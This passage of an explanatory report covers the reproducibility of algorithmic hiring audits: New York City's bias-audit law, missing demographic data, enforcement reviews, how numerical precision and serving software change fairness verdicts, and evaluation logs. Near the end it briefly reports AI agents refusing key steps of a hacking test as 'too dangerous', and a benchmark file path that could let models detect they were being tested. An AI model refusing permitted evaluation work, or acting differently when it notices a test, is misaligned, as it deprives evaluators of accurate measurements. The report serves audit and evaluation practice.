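About 16 per cent of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample used test data. In some audits, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to produce similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does. A checker with the code and the stored scores could therefore recompute every ratio exactly without learning anything about how the tool treats applicants.

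### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. DCWP prohibits inferred data, so the auditor cannot, for example, infer sex from first names. The auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculations and publishes how many there were.

Leaving them out can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, giving an impact ratio of 0.90. It also assessed 200 people of unknown sex and selected 50 of them. The true ratio depends on who they were:

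| Who the 200 people were | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so left out | 50.0% | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| 100 men and 100 women, 25 of each selected | 45.0% | 41.0% | 0.91 |
| All women | 50.0% | 38.3% | 0.77 |
| 50 selected men and 150 rejected women | 55.6% | 32.7% | 0.59 |

The last two cases are extreme, but a reader of the summary cannot rule them out. The reader cannot even calculate the 0.77, because the rule requires the employer to publish the number of people in the unknown category (200) but not how many of them the tool selected.

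Gerchick and colleagues dealt with this gap by calculating bounds. If x people are of unknown sex, and all of them belong to one group, that group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the example, the women's selection rate could be between 0.30 (180/600) and 0.63 (380/600). Dividing by the men's rate of 0.50 gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. If the summary also reported that 50 of the people who did not disclose their details were selected, the same assumption would give a single ratio, 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish this group's selection rate along with bounds of this kind.

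Data on race or sex was missing in 83 per cent of the audits they studied, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Where the audits gave the number of unknown applicants, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 if all those applicants belonged to the group in question. The researchers accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28 per cent of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.80. Even on that milder assumption, many published ratios above 0.80 are weak evidence that the tool would meet the four-fifths rule.

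### What a reader of the summary can recompute

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website, or a link to one. The summary has to include:

- the date of the audit and the date when the employer began using the tool
- the source of the data and an explanation of it
- the number of people in the unknown category
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio for every group.

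With these figures, a reader can redo the final division and check whether the tables agree. This limited recomputation does catch mistakes, including one in the city's own rule. In the CV-screening example, the table by race lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, of whom 204 were selected. The table by race and sex lists 205 men and 190 women in that group, with 90 and 82 selected, for a total of 395 applicants and 172 selections. The 13 additional applicants in the table by race cannot account for its 32 additional selections.

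The combined table matches the totals by sex, so the mistake is probably in the table by race. Correcting it would lower the Hispanic or Latino impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.

Gerchick and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in real audits. Some selection rates did not equal the number selected divided by the number of applicants. In 54 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the denominator is the highest rate. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group and covered tools from HireVue, a hiring-software vendor. Even the short impact-ratio formula left room for different readings. DCI's method of combining data sometimes meant that the comparison group was not the most-selected one.

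Readers of the summary cannot check the rates, because the individual decisions stay private. They also cannot tell whether someone removed applicants from the file, how much of the data came from the employer that posted the summary, or what cut-off score that employer uses. The summary does not have to name the auditor, the job or the version of the tool. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62 per cent of audits. The missing version numbers made it hard to tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from the tool or from the data.

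Re-running the audit or conducting a second one would require much more than the public summary, but the rule's requirements for bias audits and published results do not include keeping an evaluation log or working papers. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A careful auditor may well keep a full file, but a certifier could not assume this just because the audit complied with the law.

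The summaries can also disappear. An employer has to keep one online for only six months after it last uses the tool. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors overwriting old audits by posting new ones at the same web address, so they began to archive copies. They dropped one report from their study because someone took it down before they had saved it properly. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository run by the enforcement agency. The city has no such repository.

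### What employers published

Wright and colleagues checked how many employers had published audit reports or candidate notices. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

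| | Employers | Audit reports | Candidate notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures do not give a rate of non-compliance. If the students found no report for an employer, it might have been breaking the law, but it might also not have used such a tool, have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or have posted the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers complied but cannot show that the others did not. Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York.

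The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The search took place only a few months after enforcement began. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants.

The published results looked favourable. Of the 18 reports, 13 were distinct, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.80. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspect that employers withheld bad results. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

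Employers have a financial reason not to publish their results. The law's penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published impact ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination claim that costs the employer far more. Employers face this risk even though the hiring law sets no pass mark, because discrimination claims are brought under other laws.

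In a longer search, which took hundreds of hours, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. The reports covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They could not find a 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, though the law requires a new audit every year while an employer uses the tool.

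They also found that 53 per cent of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is hard to compare with the nine in 386 because the two studies covered different periods and counted different things. An audit may contain 20 or more ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53 per cent. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

### How the city enforced the law

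The city has relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. This is a poor fit because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to suspect that software screened their applications. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public services phone line, to report problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the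 law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and had done those behind about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample.

DCWP had examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. As part of the review, the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 companies' audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews but had not used it, and had not consulted the city's technology office.

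The 17 are potential violations, and a full investigation might clear some of them. The count also excludes employers that published no audit, because the 32 companies came from lists of published audits that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Still, the difference between one and 17 shows how much a finding of compliance can depend on the reviewer's procedure, even when the documents are public and the metric is fixed.

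DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer work with the technology office and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It would not commit to researching why complaints were so rare, looking for unreported violations or fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power to investigate proactively but rarely used it, whereas Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave DCWP no such power.

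DCWP has since gained resources and a more assertive commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The mayor has expanded the department's budget and staff, and it has a new Research and Analytics Division for data-driven investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

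## The same model on different hardware: when a fairness verdict changes

New York's audit summaries do not have to state the version of the hiring tool. Even someone who has the exact version may be unable to reproduce an audit, because two computers running the same model on the same records can produce different decisions about some people. They round numbers differently, and a tiny change in a score can push someone across a cut-off. In *Same Model, Different People*, a November 2026 study, Erzheng Zhang and Agnes Chu measured how often this happens and whether it can change a fairness audit's verdict.

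They use the term execution contract for the full set of numerical settings, software and hardware under which an evaluator runs a fixed model. It is a technical specification, not a legal contract. New York's rules for bias audits do not mention numerical precision, so an auditor can follow them fully and still leave out the execution contract.

### How computers round numbers

Computers hold most fractions in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the effect of this limit with a decimal format that keeps three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but the format can hold only 1,250.

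Because of this rounding, the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer with the same three-digit format starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice. Each time, 1,004 rounds back to 1,000, so the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model with four billion parameters does billions of additions to produce one score, and different chips and programs do them in different orders.

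The common formats also differ in how many digits they keep:

| Format | Bits for the fraction | 0.7 after rounding | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 52 | 0.7000000000000000 | Scientific computing |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.69999999 | Conventional machine learning |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.70020 | Faster matrix multiplication on NVIDIA chips |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.69922 | Storing and running language models |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 3 | 0.68750 | Cheaper, faster serving of language models |

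TF32 numbers occupy 32 bits in memory, but the chip rounds them to 10 fraction bits before multiplying. "Strict FP32" means the chip does not do this rounding. With FP8, software usually rescales the numbers before rounding them, so the error in practice differs from the one in the table.

An auditor may not know which arithmetic the computer used. TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime, two widely used frameworks, turn on TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA chips, even when the model is stored in FP32.

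### When rounding can change a decision

Suppose a system selects everyone who scores at least 0.5, and rounding lowers each score by 0.0004. An applicant with an exact score of 0.5003 drops to 0.4999 and loses the place. An applicant with 0.52 is unaffected. If s is the score under the reference arithmetic, t is the threshold and δ is the change in the score, a decision can flip only if

|s − t| ≤ |δ|

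A decision flips only when an error moves a score across the threshold, so the number of flips in a group depends on the size and direction of the errors and on how many of the group's members score close to the threshold.

The last of these can affect groups unequally. By default, Apple's machine-learning framework cuts digits off instead of rounding to the nearest value. When Zhang and Chu ran a small neural network this way on an employment task, 31 people moved from rejected to selected and nobody moved the other way. Among those who had been just below the threshold, 27 of 38 men moved up, but only 4 of 33 women did. Zhang and Chu treat this as an illustration of the mechanism, since 31 changes among 75,763 people are too few to establish a disparity.

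### What the study varied

The records came from four public datasets:

| Task | Test records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 39,133 | Whether a Californian earns more than $50,000 |
| Employment | 75,763 | Whether a Californian has a job |
| Mortgages | 69,370 | Whether a lender approved a home loan in California |
| Readmission | 19,938 | Whether a diabetes patient returns to hospital within 30 days |

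Zhang and Chu tested logistic regression, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, which are all conventional types of model. They also tested two language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B-Instruct (4 billion parameters) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion). For the language models, they wrote each person's record as text, followed by a question with two possible one-word answers. They calculated each person's score from the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, so the model did not have to generate text.

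The experiment changed only the execution contract and kept the model, records, threshold and audit code the same. It used GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple, and nearly every contract was run twice. The reference was FP64 for the smaller models and strict FP32 for the 24-billion-parameter model, which needs several GPUs to run in FP64.

Some of the contracts changed only the arithmetic and left the stored model unchanged, so the arithmetic must have caused any change in a decision. Others were configurations that companies use to deploy models, with BF16, FP8 or 8-bit numbers. These can also round the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and may use different software, so a changed decision shows only that the configuration as a whole made a difference.

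For each contract, they computed the demographic-parity gap, the equalized-odds gap and the impact ratio between groups. They applied the four-fifths rule to the impact ratio and passed each gap if it was no more than 0.05, a tolerance they chose for diagnosis and do not present as a standard of fairness.

### Which decisions changed

Strict FP32 was as good as FP64. On three different GPUs, it changed none of the 4-billion-parameter model's 204,204 decisions. Faster arithmetic changed some of them, as these results from one NVIDIA H100 show:

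| Contract | Decisions changed | GPU cost per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 (reference) | – | $39.43 |
| Strict FP32 | 0 | $42.49 |
| TF32 | 41 | $9.81 |
| BF16 | 586 | $5.63 |
| BF16, served with vLLM | 448 | $12.93 |
| FP8, served with vLLM | 3,654 | $12.40 |

vLLM is a popular program for serving language models. The rows also differ in software and in how many records the GPU handled together, so precision does not explain all of the cost difference. The premium for strict arithmetic also depends on the chip. Strict FP32 took 4.3 times as much GPU time as TF32 on the H100, but only 1.6 times as much on an RTX 4090, a cheaper NVIDIA card.

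TF32 changed 41 decisions on the H100 and 39 on the RTX 4090, but only 22 records changed on both. For a few people near the cut-off, the decision therefore depended on which GPU the operator used. Because all the flips involve scores near the threshold, chance alone would have produced about 14 shared records. The overlap clearly exceeded chance only in the mortgage task.

Across all the models, these flips were too rare under the arithmetic-only contracts to change any of the 312 verdicts in the planned tests. One verdict changed in a later analysis that used survey weights, which count each respondent by the number of Californians they represent. A gap of 0.04999, just inside the tolerance, became 0.0501 on one GPU and 0.0503 on the other.

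FP8 changed 1.8 per cent of all decisions and 4.1 per cent of those about hospital readmission. If a hospital had room in a follow-up programme for the 10 per cent of cases with the highest scores, switching to FP8 would have replaced 232 of the 1,994 cases flagged. The model was barely better than chance at this task, so the figure can't be used to estimate harm to patients. Many scores that doctors use at the bedside are unaffected because they are sums of small whole numbers, which even BF16 handles exactly.

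### An audit that failed in FP32 and passed in FP8

The clearest change of verdict came from the 24-billion-parameter model. Zhang and Chu audited its employment predictions for differences between men and women, using 20,000 records:

| Contract | Share selected | Demographic-parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 44.7% | 0.0567 (fail) | 0.0515 (fail) |
| BF16 | 46.3% | 0.0554 (fail) | 0.0520 (fail) |
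| BF16, served with vLLM | 46.1% | 0.0516 (fail) | 0.0464 (pass) |
| FP8, served with vLLM | 54.4% | 0.0417 (pass) | 0.0394 (pass) |

Switching programs at the same precision was enough to change the equalized-odds result to a pass. Changing from BF16 to FP8 within vLLM did the same for demographic parity.

All three FP8 runs gave identical scores, so repeating the FP8 run would not have revealed the problem. An auditor who tested only one version would have reached the same verdict every time, a pass for FP8 or a fail for strict FP32.

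FP8 raised most of the scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the result does not show that FP8 is fairer. Of the 2,156 decisions it changed, 2,044 went from rejection to selection. The selection rate rose from 41.9 to 52.3 per cent for women and from 47.6 to 56.5 per cent for men, although only 45.4 per cent of the people in the data had jobs. When Zhang and Chu made each version select the same number of people, FP8 failed on demographic parity, with a gap of 0.0541. It still passed on equalized odds, with a gap of 0.0481, but the difference from strict FP32 was small enough to be chance.

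The original fail was also uncertain. To estimate how much the gaps would vary in other samples, the researchers repeatedly resampled the 20,000 records. Under strict FP32, the 95 per cent interval was 0.043 to 0.070 for the demographic-parity gap and 0.033 to 0.070 for the equalized-odds gap. Both intervals include 0.05, so a different sample of similar people could have passed under strict FP32 too. With survey weights, the strict FP32 version already passed on equalized odds.

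### How much the changed verdicts matter

Across all the models, deployment configurations changed eight of the 80 pass-or-fail verdicts on the two gaps. All eight were among the 22 verdicts whose sampling interval included 0.05. Three of the eight changes would disappear without the mortgage data's category for joint applications, such as those by a man and a woman together.

This pattern is reassuring because a careful auditor would probably already have treated the affected verdicts as uncertain, but it is not a reliable rule. At a different threshold, chosen later to match the share of people with jobs, FP8 cut the smaller language model's equalized-odds gap from 0.0736 to 0.0458. That changed the verdict from fail to pass, even though the sampling interval, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the tolerance.

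No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, the only criterion in the study that comes from regulation. In the employment audit, the impact ratio rose from 0.88 under strict FP32 to 0.93 under FP8, both above the rule's 0.80 threshold.

Retraining a model can change more of its decisions than altering its arithmetic does. When Zhang and Chu retrained the small neural network from a different random starting point, between 3.4 and 8.0 per cent of its decisions changed, depending on the task. Arithmetic-only contracts changed at most 31 of its decisions on any task. But a retrained model is a new model, and its owner would probably expect to need a new audit, whereas a company might move an audited model to cheaper GPUs without thinking of it as a change.

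### The audit stability protocol

If the verdict depends on the execution contract, an auditee could try several and submit the one that passes. Zhang and Chu call this contract shopping. Their audit stability protocol therefore has the auditor, or the standard the auditor follows, decide which contracts to test. It has six steps:

1. **Declare.** Before scoring anything, the auditor lists the contracts, groups, weights and tests. The contracts must include the one used in deployment, strict FP32 and a high-precision reference.
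2. **Check.** For every run, the auditor confirms that the computer is using the declared settings.
3. **Score.** The auditor runs the model under each contract at least twice, in separate processes.
4. **Measure.** The auditor counts the decisions that changed and finds the lowest and highest value of each statistic across all the runs.
5. **Classify.** The auditor labels each verdict by whether it held under every contract and whether the sample was large enough to settle it.
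6. **Resolve.** If a verdict depends on the contract, the auditor bases it on the contract used in deployment or specifies the contract more tightly, and reports which.

The range from step 4 is called the stability interval. For a statistic M, with value M(c, r) in run r of contract c, it is

I(M) = [min M(c, r), max M(c, r)]

taken over every declared contract and every run. A verdict is "numerically robust" if it is the same in all of them and "contract-dependent" if it is not. The protocol is a multiverse analysis in which only the execution contract varies.

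The protocol reports the stability interval separately from sampling uncertainty, which the interval does not measure. In the employment audit, the demographic-parity gap was 0.0567 under strict FP32 and 0.0568 under TF32. If the auditor declares only those two contracts, the fail verdict is numerically robust, but the sampling interval still leaves it unsettled. Adding the three deployment configurations widens the stability interval to [0.0417, 0.0568] and makes the verdict contract-dependent.

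The choice of contracts also limits what the auditor can claim. An auditor may test just one deployment, with the two controls. To claim that a verdict will hold wherever the company runs the model, the auditor has to test every configuration the company may use. If the company later changes the GPU, its driver or the software, the audit remains valid only if scoring the same records again gives the same decisions and verdicts.

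Testing every record under every contract takes a lot of GPU time for large models. For the 24-billion-parameter model, a million decisions took about 116 hours in strict FP32, compared with 5 in BF16. Zhang and Chu suggest measuring the largest rounding error on a sample, then rescoring only the records whose scores lie within that distance of the threshold. This would be faster, but they have not validated it, and it could miss a flip if a record outside the sample had a larger error.

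### What the audit record contains

Zhang and Chu also published a sample record for the employment audit. It contains:

- the model's name, exact revision and number of parameters, with a hash of its weights
- the test records, the groups and the minimum group sizes
- the threshold and how the researchers set it
- the tests and tolerances
- the software versions, GPUs and precision settings for each contract
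- a hash of the scores from each run, with the gaps and verdicts
- the stability and sampling intervals.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly be different, so a checker can confirm that two files match without comparing them line by line. The sample record describes the test data in words, but a hash would be safer. The researchers checked a hash for every weight and input file before running the conventional models.

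Version pinning means recording the exact release of every program so that a checker can install the same ones. For strict FP32, the sample record lists transformers 5.18.0, PyTorch 2.11.0 and CUDA 12.9. Recording only "PyTorch on an NVIDIA GPU" would not be enough, since defaults can change between releases.

A matching hash is strong evidence that a re-run reproduced the scores, but a mismatch may not matter. Two runs of the BF16 version in vLLM gave scores with the hash 5bdc7137, and a third gave 98b963c6. Only four decisions differed in the third run, and no verdict changed. The auditor should keep the scores as well as their hashes, so that a checker can find out what changed.

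The record also shows whether the GPU used the declared arithmetic. Before each arithmetic-only run, the researchers multiplied two test matrices and compared the product with the FP64 result. The relative error was about 0.0000004 in strict FP32 and 0.0003 in TF32, so the test would reveal whether TF32 had been left on. The test confirms the setting but does not check every calculation in the model.

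Even these records are incomplete by the study's own definition. None of the runs recorded the version of the matrix multiplication library, and the vLLM runs did not record how the program grouped and scheduled the work. If another company hosts the model, the auditor cannot verify the settings, run the matrix test or see which low-level routines the computer used. Under the protocol, the auditor should mark such a contract as unverified.

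### Models that give different answers to the same question

The employment audit read the model's scores directly, which avoided a further difficulty faced by the many chatbot audits that depend on the text a chatbot writes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each one at random according to its probabilities. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time.

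A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too.

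The answers differed because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes several requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. A user cannot see or control how busy the server is. When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the replacement routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

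Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens, but removing numerical differences requires fixed routines and serving that does not depend on the batch. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, a checker can run the model once and look for an exact match if the model, software and device are all fixed. Real services often mix different GPUs and software, so a checker usually cannot expect an exact match.

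Changing the numerical precision alters written answers far more often than it altered the decisions in the fairness audits. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware at temperature zero. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the test. Rounding can change a token at any of hundreds of points in a long answer, but at only one in a yes-or-no decision. The different text may still mean the same thing, so an auditor needs to check whether the score also changed.

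A model's score sometimes changes a great deal with the program used to run it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same GPU with five serving programs and a reference program. One model scored 78.5 per cent on a set of school maths problems with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

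Most of this gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama applied a penalty for repeated text and added an extra marker to the start of the prompt. Turning off the repetition penalty alone raised the score by 11.7 points. An auditor who recorded only the model, prompt and temperature would have missed both defaults. The choice of program also changed the success rate of prompts designed to defeat one model's safeguards by 8.9 percentage points, so it matters for safety audits too.

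Researchers often leave out this information. Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 machine-learning papers whose authors had run language models themselves but had published no code, and only 36 per cent named the program they had used to run them. For a model on the auditor's own machines, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the program and its version, the exact model file, the precision, the hardware, the settings and how the program formats prompts. For a hosted model, the auditor can record only the provider's name for the model, the date, the settings in the request and any version identifier that the service returns.

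### Hosted models that change without notice

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. To look for such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each model the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little for the reasons above, so the researchers looked for a clear shift in their averages from one day to the next.

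The researchers found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 of the hosted models. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so nobody outside the companies has confirmed the changes. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

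At GPT-4.1's prices, an auditor could run this test on one model every hour for a year for about 14 cents. Running it before, during and after an audit would give some evidence of whether the system stayed the same throughout, and a later shift would be a reason to repeat the audit. But the test requires the provider to reveal the probabilities, which were available for only 23 per cent of the models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

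### Repeated runs and error bars

An auditor who cannot make the system repeat itself exactly can instead run the test several times and report the spread. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six AI coding agents ten times each on the same set of software problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. A one-point improvement between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent has got better.

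More runs remove only part of the uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With N questions and K runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

√(data variance / N + prediction variance / (N × K))

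In a fairness audit, the questions are people's records. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people from one group, with a data variance of 0.20 and a prediction variance of 0.05. One run gives a selection rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces it only to 1.4 points because every run uses the same 1,000 people, so the auditor needs more people to reduce it much further.

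A common mistake is to treat the ten runs as 10,000 separate people, which would give a standard error of 0.5 points, about a third of the correct figure. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating standard errors, cites work by Miller in which the correct ones could be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

Repetition is more useful for comparing two versions of a system on the same questions, because the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out and most of what remains is usually prediction noise. In Wang's example of a test with 164 programming problems, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems. Matching the answers problem by problem and averaging over several runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. An auditor can use the same approach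 to test whether a new GPU or serving program has changed a fairness gap.

If another AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ignoring them made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in its tests on safety and political ideology. An auditor who uses an AI grader should therefore try more than one grader and set of instructions, and include the variation in the error bars.

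Official guidance is still at an early stage. In early 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked for comments on draft practices for automated tests of language models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for making AI evaluations reproducible are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, warns that common ways of analysing test results may not accurately measure the uncertainty in those results.

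## Evaluation logs: what must be stored to replay a test

Repeating a test costs money, and a hosted model may have changed since the original run. A checker with a full evaluation log can often avoid both problems, because the log contains the model's original answers.

Developers use the word "log" for two kinds of record. A system log records ordinary use, for example that a hiring tool gave applicant 4,817 a score of 62 on 3 March and a recruiter rejected her. An evaluation log records a test, so it also needs the scoring rule, the settings and the correct answer for each case that has one. An auditor may take data from system logs, as New York's rules on historical data encourage, but those logs do not document the audit.

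### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring, be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use.

The article specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must record at least when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the system logs they control for at least six months.

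ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, to fill in the detail. It became a draft international standard in 2025 and describes common requirements and an information model for recording events.

The Act covers test records separately, in Annex IV, which requires a provider's technical documentation to include "test logs" and signed, dated test reports. It does not define what a test log contains, so auditors have to look to software and research practice for a template.

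### One log, field by field

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. As Inspect's *Log Files* explains, the software writes a log for every task it evaluates. Suppose an auditor uses it to test a language model that screens the CVs of 200 men and 200 women. Each CV is one "sample", and the log would contain:

| Part of the log | What Inspect records |
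|---|---|
| Task | Name, version, source file and arguments |
| Code | The saved version of the code, a flag for unsaved changes, and the version of each software package |
| Dataset | Name, location, number of samples and their IDs |
| Model | Name, and settings such as temperature |
| Each sample | The input, the target answer, the full conversation, the model's output and any use of tools |
| Scores | The scoring method, its options and the score for each sample |
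| Errors and limits | Error messages, retries, and any time or length limit that stopped a sample |
| Results | Samples planned, samples completed and the overall metrics |

The flag for unsaved changes is easy to overlook. If the auditor edits the scoring code and runs the test without saving a new version, the version number in the log identifies code that did not produce the results.

The model field is less reliable, because a provider can change the model behind a name. For several large providers, Inspect also stores the ID of each request, so an auditor can ask the provider about a particular answer. It also records when a fallback model replied instead of the one requested. The log has no standard field for the GPU, so the auditor has to add the rest of the execution contract by hand.

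The auditor also has to add each applicant's sex, which Inspect can store as sample metadata, and leave sample logging on. If a user switches it off, a checker will have the totals but not the answers behind them.

### Scoring the stored answers again

A second party who has the samples can score the answers again without calling the model. Inspect's *Scoring Workflow* describes how to apply the original scorer or a different one to a finished log. By default, the software saves the result as a new file and keeps the old scores beside the new ones. Rescoring with the original scorer is a form of recomputation, while using a different one tests whether the result depended on how the auditor marked the answers.

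Inspect's *Log Viewer* gives an example of a trivial scoring mistake, in which the scorer treated "1,242" and "1242.00" as different answers. A checker could correct the scorer and rescore every stored answer within minutes.

Unreadable answers can do more damage. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a verdict, which counts in the denominator of a metric, from an answer that the scorer could not judge. Suppose the CV-screening model selects 100 of the 200 men and 70 of the 200 women, rejects 105 women, and gives garbled replies for the other 25:

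| Treatment of the 25 garbled replies | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out as unscored | 70/175 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Counted as not selected | 70/200 = 0.35 | 0.70 |

The first treatment meets the four-fifths rule and the second does not. The final ratio alone does not show which treatment the auditor used, but a checker with the log can find the 25 replies, read them and calculate both ratios.

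If the scorer is a language model, the checker has to call it again, but still doesn't need to call the model under test. Rescoring with the log's own scorer is also a security risk because it runs code specified in the log, so Inspect's documentation advises users to do it only with logs they trust. A checker who doubts the auditee should supply a separate scorer and work on an isolated computer.

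Reading the conversations can reveal problems that the scorers were not designed to detect. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking test on which AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) did unexpectedly badly. The logs showed agents declining key steps, often calling them "too dangerous", so the low score partly reflected unwillingness rather than lack of skill. Searching for words such as "sorry" found only some of the refusals, because models phrased them in many ways.

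Dubois and colleagues also mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and nobody could have found it from the scores.

Rescoring cannot show that the named model wrote the answers. Showing that may require cryptographic proof if the model is secret. Rescoring also cannot show what the model would do on another attempt, which requires running the test again. Inspect can do this using settings exported from the log, provided the code, data and model are still available.

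### A replay with one fact changed

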